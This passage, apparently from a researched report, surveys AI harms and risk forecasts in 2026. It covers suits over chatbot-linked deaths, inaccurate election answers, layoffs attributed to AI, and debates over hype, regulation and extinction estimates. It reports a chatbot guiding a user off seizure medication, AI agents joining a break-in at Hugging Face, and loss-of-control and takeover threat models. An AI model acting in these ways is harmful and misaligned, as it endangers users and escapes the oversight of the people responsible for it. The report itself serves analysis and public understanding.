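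More such suits followed during the year. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits is weak evidence of the number of deaths because it also depends on how many lawyers are interested in such cases.

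### The death of Bowen Wan

One of the latest cases shows what a written record can and cannot establish. Bowen Wan, a Chinese citizen living in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She had lost her job and was lonely, according to The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). In 2025 she sent or received an average of more than 1,500 ChatGPT messages a week, sometimes late into the night, and consulted it about her medication and other life decisions.

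Wan was taking 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. ChatGPT helped her reduce the dose toward zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors told the newspaper this was unsafe and could set off seizures. In early February 2026, she was arguing with her father, Qun Wan, on the phone when the line went silent. Her death was a case of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

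Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their central allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for coming off the drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death.

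The parents have to show that ChatGPT gave the advice, that Wan stopped the drug because of it, and that stopping led to her death. The first should be easy because the messages still exist. The second is harder. People with epilepsy sometimes stop their medication without such advice, and she could have found a schedule elsewhere, though probably without getting answers to her doubts at midnight. The medical link is uncertain too. About one adult with epilepsy in a thousand dies suddenly in this way each year, including some who take their medication, but uncontrolled seizures greatly raise the risk.

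Even if all those links hold, a court would have to decide how to divide responsibility between OpenAI and an adult who chose to follow the advice. Her isolation makes that choice look less free, and it left fewer people around her who might have noticed what she was doing.

### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots also give bad answers to people who aren't in distress. They answer questions about elections by combining information from web pages, some of which are out of date, and often state the result confidently.

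Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Researchers asked the services common questions about 63 close races, using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

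In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Wrong or outdated facts appeared in a third of Claude's voting answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

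Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results through the ordinary website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found similar problems when it analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. Many of the errors came from websites that also seemed to be partly AI-written, so one AI system was repeating another's mistakes. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study that put the failure rate at nearly a third, though that figure includes incomplete answers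 as well as outdated ones.

AI clearly produced these errors, but the tests counted answers and did not measure how many people lost the chance to vote. Someone given the wrong date may see the right one on a poster. There is also no comparison with how often people get wrong information from an ordinary search or a neighbour.

The gap between one in ten and one in three suggests that some of these companies could do much better. When researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish, the services refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date, but it means Spanish speakers have to look elsewhere more often.

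### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the count covers only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out jobs that employers never advertised and teams that shrank as people left.

That is about 5,000 layoffs a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month. Goldman estimated that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that announced layoffs may be the smaller part of the effect.

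The monthly numbers are a good reason not to take the attributions literally. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count:

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts that employers attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The November figure comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI can't have replaced so many people in spring, almost nobody in October and thousands again in November. The count is based on announcements, so a few large ones can dominate a month. In November, Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Ohio and the consumer products industry led that month's totals, so this one multi-year plan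 may account for much of the jump.

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts, since it sounds better to investors than falling sales. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, notes that evidence of productivity gains at work is still scarce, which makes it harder to believe that software has taken over the work of the people laid off. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) finds that labour data don't support the employers' explanation. A company may instead cut staff to pay for chips and data centres, in which case AI would in a sense be the cause even if it couldn't do the workers' jobs. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

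Better evidence comes from comparing groups of workers. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). This approach accounts for people whom companies never hired, but it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Some of those occupations had also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back.

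So far, the job losses are too small to show in the economy as a whole. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts October unemployment at 4.1%, and employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. However, an unemployed graphic designer can't easily take one of those jobs, and they end when the building is finished.

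### What incident databases count

People often use incident databases to measure AI harm with a single number. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports, mostly news stories, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors group reports about the same event into one entry. Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

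The database can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents because it doesn't record how often people used AI, and nobody has to report incidents to it. If use doubled while entries rose 56%, there would be 22% fewer entries per use. Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate because they know how many flights took off and airlines have to report accidents.

The entries also differ enormously in size. One entry can cover 3 million sexualised images, and another a single lawyer who cited a court case that a chatbot invented. Whether an incident is recorded depends on whether journalists notice it. They can easily spot a fake video of a politician, but an applicant whom software unfairly rejected may never find out, so the databases probably miss most discrimination.

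The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news articles. This is faster than gathering them by hand, but the results still depend on what the press covers. METR's list of 44 incidents with AI agents has the same limit, since METR chose well-documented cases. These collections are useful for learning how AI fails and finding cases worth investigating, but a rising total could mean that AI has become more dangerous, more common or more newsworthy.

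### The case that Gebru, Bender and Hanna make

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the harms from AI in use today are documented, that they fall mostly on people with little power, and that particular companies and officials cause them and could stop. The subtitle of *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023) calls for "grounded science that investigates real harms", in contrast to what it calls glorified press releases about existential risks. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna also describe workers in Kenya, Uganda and India who label disturbing material to train AI systems. Both authors want people, not software, to make government decisions that affect someone's liberty, health or livelihood.

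Their position hasn't softened in 2026. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god". It quotes their book's claim that "Doomers" and "Boosters" are two sides of the same coin, because both assume that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the 16 November episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accuse leading Democrats of courting "'AI safety' grifters" after an election in which voters rejected data centres.

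Gebru puts more weight on resources. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview from 5 November, she discusses the environmental toll of data centres, which she thinks aren't really necessary. *Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) takes a related view, objecting that hype concentrates money and power in the AI industry, and would do so even if the claims were accurate.

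In their essay on the summer's news, Gebru and Bender apply the argument about responsibility to the break-in at Hugging Face. They see the break-in as a security failure and think that calling a model "runaway" shifts blame from the company to its product. According to the Turkish version, bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), such language also advertises the product as superhuman. Weak security explains why the agents succeeded, but a complete account also has to explain why hundreds of them joined in.

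The record supports their three claims unevenly. The harms are documented, some very well. They often fall on people with little power, such as the women and children in the Grok images or Spanish-speaking voters, but many of the workers whose jobs seem most exposed are graduates in well-paid fields. The causes are easy to identify for sexual images and much harder to identify for layoffs.

These critics also deny that current systems could become superintelligent. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. The term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text, and grouping them together suggests one technology that can do everything. She also argues that the assumption that learning and intelligence are computable is unfounded.

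This is a fair warning against treating success at protein folding as a sign of progress in chatbots. It applies less to the evidence for self-improvement, which concerns one line of systems. METR's test results and the 2026 proofs came from particular language models and don't depend on what the technology is called.

But the case about harm doesn't need the denial. Grok's images injured the people in them regardless of what language models may become.

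### Whether ordinary law can cope

A common reply to these critics is that the harms are real but limited. On this view, a biased hiring tool can't end civilisation, victims can sue, and companies that lose in court will fix their products, but lawsuits would be no remedy if an AI escaped human control.

None of the harms from AI in use today comes close to threatening everyone, but their total has no fixed limit. If a product has a billion users, a failure that affects one in ten thousand of them can hurt 100,000 people, and that number grows as more people use the product.

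Existing discrimination law can easily handle simple cases of harm from AI, but subtler ones take the courts much longer. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after its software had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. By contrast, Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and needed more than two years even to get permission to include other applicants in the lawsuit.

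In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits by families, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself. The companies avoided a verdict and the terms were confidential, so the settlements left open how far a chatbot's maker is liable for what the chatbot tells a user. Wan's parents are now raising that question.

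Rules meant to prevent harm work only if somebody enforces them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies for a December 2025 report and found at least 17.

Congress had to fill gaps in existing law on fake sexual images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But it gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours, and Grok's users produced millions of images during that year. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations within weeks, but by then people had already seen and copied many of the pictures.

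Fraud was illegal long before AI, but the people who commit it can be hard to catch because they may be on another continent. A voter who goes to the polls on the wrong day because of a chatbot's error has little chance of compensation, since a lost vote has no price and the voter may not have saved the answer. Companies are generally free to replace their staff with software, so most people who lose their jobs that way have no grounds to sue. Legislatures would have to help them, through unemployment insurance or retraining.

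## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with harm from AI after it happened. To prepare for self-improving AI, they would have to act on forecasts. How much they should trust a forecast depends on what informed people expect and how accurate those people's past predictions were.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. The authors meant it as a fast scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, explains that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median (the date by which he thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened) had already slipped to 2028. Other authors had later medians.

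Over the next 19 months, Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | end of 2028 |
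| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April revision. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed, but three months later the dates had changed a great deal.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think the last milestone in the table will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their central forecast is now close to what was a fast scenario in 2025.

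METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds more than any other evidence. They calculate from its figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even the fastest version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

They then extended several trends. The growth of AI's "research taste" (its judgment about which experiments to run) gives July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out gives late 2027, and staff estimates of uplift give mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

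The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company. The dates also depend on METR's estimates, which are uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7, leaving much less to explain.

The February date is the least reliable. When an outcome is nearly impossible under a model, only the model's most extreme runs match it, and they may be extreme for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the newest models' scores on TASTE, which were no better than chance. The authors say they published in a hurry and could not determine with confidence why their model had been wrong, though they think errors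 are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If METR's assessment also drove this revision, the two groups' new dates are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Eighteen months of predictions, scored

Benjamin Todd, a writer who has long argued that very capable AI could come soon, compared recent forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that AI experts underestimated progress, and that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it more.

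| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
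| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

On both benchmarks Todd had been more optimistic than most, so others missed by more.

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 339 experts, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

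Experts and superforecasters ranked in the same order in an earlier project by the institute. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating catastrophic risks. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025.

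But some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the median answers in a survey about 2025 were close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their only large miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, by 20 points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with what happened over the next six years and judged their answers on 32 milestones "just right".

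Todd has a plausible explanation for this pattern. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many people, including Todd, forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so their forecasts were too slow. That one wrong guess would produce the misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons, so they aren't separate failures. They are therefore weaker evidence that the next forecasts will be too slow than their number suggests.

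Forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that, whatever the outcome, at most half of them could be right. Respondents were overconfident on every question.

Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen within six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives famous forecasters a much worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as wrong, from Hinton, Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which makes misses more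 likely.

Two of the four erred in different ways. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic it was writing a "large majority" of the merged code by August 2026, so for his own company the prediction was more early than wrong. Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, but their numbers are still rising. Insiders seem to be better at forecasting software than at forecasting how other professions will use it.

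### From benchmarks to take-off

Forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well have shown that they can extend trends. A take-off would break the trend, and their record in 2024 suggests that forecasters are worst at predicting breaks. They might fail to predict a take-off, or they might overcorrect for their recent miss and predict one that doesn't happen.

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it made predictions of both kinds. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Todd considers this record among the best.

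The average hides AI's boost to research, which matters most for self-improvement. According to a comment thread at Second Thoughts, the group estimated at the time that this boost was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmarks, data centres and revenue were much closer to the predictions. By November, the same group thought AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates use different measures, but such a large change within a year means that AI's contribution jumped, that nobody could measure it well, or both. Being right about revenue did not help the group forecast AI's effect on research.

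A second reason for caution is that people who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now.

Hardly any forecasts about loss of control can be scored. Loss of control depends on how agents behave, how well companies monitor them and what governments do, and few people made checkable predictions about any of these. Cotra, who studies the subject professionally, was surprised by what the agents did at Hugging Face.

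Still, a poor record of forecasting AI progress is some reason to doubt forecasts of AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. If the superforecasters' figure was low partly because they expected AI to develop slowly, then by their own reasoning it was too low. Nobody can say by how much, because they may have been right to doubt that capable AI would be lethal.

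### Interviews and surveys about automated research

The most detailed evidence on what researchers think about self-improvement comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They worked at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

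The interviewees largely agreed that agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into developers that work alone. Their predictions diverged after that point. All accepted that recursive improvement was possible, but they disagreed about when it might come and what to do about it. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

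Twenty out of 25 is a large share, but the sample is small, and people who agree to talk about automated research are more likely to name it as a danger. The interviews also took place before most of the progress at Anthropic that METR measured.

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked small groups of experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was about 20% among experts and about 8% among superforecasters. The question was about the whole field, so METR's later finding of a rough doubling at Anthropic doesn't settle it, but 8% now looks low.

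The subject has since moved into the mainstream of the field. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher can favour that policy and still think disaster is unlikely.

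The research group AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys on researchers' expectations. In the latest full round, now two years old, respondents forecast a Millennium-type solution in 2054. That forecast was far off, so the survey's other dates are better read as a record of opinion in late 2024 than as a guide to the 2030s.

### Why estimates of extinction differ so much

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gives less than 0.01%. Hinton gives 10–20%, Bengio 20%, Yudkowsky more than 95% and Yampolskiy 99.9%.

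These people are estimating different outcomes. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include a future in which people survive without any power. The list gives 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he used that figure for the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

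Wording matters even in careful surveys. AI Impacts' 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published, had 2,778 respondents and was then the largest survey of AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Different respondents, chosen at random, saw different versions:

| Cause of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median answer |
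|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the third answer should be no higher than the first. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Question wording had an even larger effect on dates. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every *occupation* until 2116.

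A different format can change the answer by much more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower.

AI Impacts argues that this doesn't undermine its 5%, because someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, whereas they should give lower ones if reflection led people to tiny probabilities. These are good arguments about what respondents meant, but they don't show that respondents had any sound basis for choosing 5% over 0.5%. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates.

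The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard about the danger, using a close variant of the first question in the table. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from groups that work on such risks gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

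Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out critics' objections to the AI Impacts survey, including its links to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and if worried people were more likely to take part, the 5% median would be too high. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, so this kind of bias can't explain much of the result.

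*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least worried. This could mean that learning the arguments persuades people, or equally that people who are already worried are the ones who learn them.

The most basic reason the estimates differ so much is that there are no past cases. A weather forecaster who says 10% can check whether it rains on about one such day in ten. There is no record of any species building superintelligence, so estimates have to come from arguments, and people who find different arguments convincing reach different numbers. Experience may never show who was right, because human survival through the century would be consistent with both a 0.01% and a 20% forecast of extinction.

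### Whether to defer to insiders

People at AI companies see models months before anyone else and know how much of the research those models do. By Todd's scoring, they also have the better recent record. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, warned of "a real risk" that AI will improve too fast for people to understand or control it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

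But someone who expects AI to fall short has less reason to join an AI company, and the staff hold shares that are worth more if AI succeeds. Daily use of the tools doesn't guarantee good judgment of them either. In a 2025 METR study, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the staff agree, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign.

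Selection affects outsiders too. The researchers most impressed by the technology have often left universities to work on it, so those who remain may be more sceptical than the field as a whole. Company staff who are most afraid may resign, as Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, did in September 2026. Those who stay are then calmer on average. Some sceptics also avoid surveys. When AI Impacts asked people why they had declined, two of the 12 who answered said they didn't want to help the campaign to slow AI or draw attention away from present problems. The gap that Field and colleagues found between companies and universities could therefore exist even if everyone had seen the same evidence.

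One way to partly correct for selection effects is to give more weight to changes of mind, like that of METR's staff, than to levels of concern. Selection largely determines people's initial views, but it has less influence on the direction in which new evidence changes them.

It is reasonable to defer to insiders on what AI will be able to do over the next year or two, with Todd's allowance for delay. On loss of control, insiders know more than outsiders about how AI agents behave and how well their own company monitors them, but they have no tested record of predicting disasters. They also have no special insight into politics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign policy specialists asked about 2035 disagreed on almost everything except that governments are failing to keep pace with AI.

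## Are the warnings hype, and do they distract?

Much of the evidence on self-improving AI comes from people whose companies sell AI, so their motives matter to anyone relying on it. Some critics say companies warn of danger because it is profitable. Another complaint, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of existential risk draws concern or resources away from near-term harms. Either complaint could be right without the other, since even an honest warning can distract people.

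### How a warning can sell

A company that warns its software might escape human control is also advertising how capable the software is. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, made this argument in September 2026, according to ifeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日* (2026; roughly, "AI companies keep warning of doomsday"). She thought many researchers and executives were truly worried, but also that investors might value a company more highly if its models sounded more dangerous.

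A warning about AI can also be an argument for spending more on it. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, took Anthropic's June post to imply that companies need more computing power before they ever risk losing control. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same two weeks.

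Anthropic's share listing gives the critics their best example, because it came soon after two reports of faster AI progress that could have attracted investors. METR published its finding of roughly doubled progress on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. On 19 November it listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were offered at $83 and closed at $97 that day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

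Amodei treats AI self-improvement as a danger in his public essays, but Anthropic is also selling it to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop" is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) traces the pitch to a leaked 2023 investor presentation, which promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching".

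But the prospectus doesn't fit well with the idea that fear sells shares. It does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). However, companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so length is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. Mowshowitz found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. If its managers thought fear raised the share price, they had reason to emphasize the danger instead.

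The share price itself is weak evidence. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that Anthropic's valuation was far below the $2 trillion people had originally expected. But a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had just made investors less enthusiastic about AI shares, and they were already worried about the industry's debts.

### David Sacks and "regulatory capture"

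Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, alleged regulatory capture on 30 November, after Amodei published a plan for legislation on the most advanced AI. Sacks argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

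The argument that required testing and audits would favor large AI companies is economically sound. Suppose they cost $10 million for each model. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, so it would spend less than 0.01% of that on one model. A startup with $50 million would have to spend 20% of its money. Some startups would give up, and the remaining companies would face less competition.

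Anthropic also has a reason to want regulation. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Supporters of regulation can be suspicious too. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

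Whether Sacks is right about a particular law depends on which models it covers. Legislators can exempt models below a certain size, so that the fixed costs fall only on companies that can afford them. But this could also exempt the smaller models that, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long worried safety advocates because anyone can download them and strip their safeguards. The more of these models a law covers, the stronger Sacks's objection becomes.

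The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, makes nearly the opposite accusation. It says that Anthropic refused to back California's AI safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions, and that experts have criticised the company's leaked draft of a federal bill as too weak. Rules light enough for Anthropic could still be too heavy for a startup, but the institute's examples fit a company that wants light rules better than one that wants expensive rules to keep rivals out.

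In September, Sacks had proposed a test of the companies' sincerity: if they fear superintelligence, they can simply agree not to build it. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", or to replace product liability with an approval process (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

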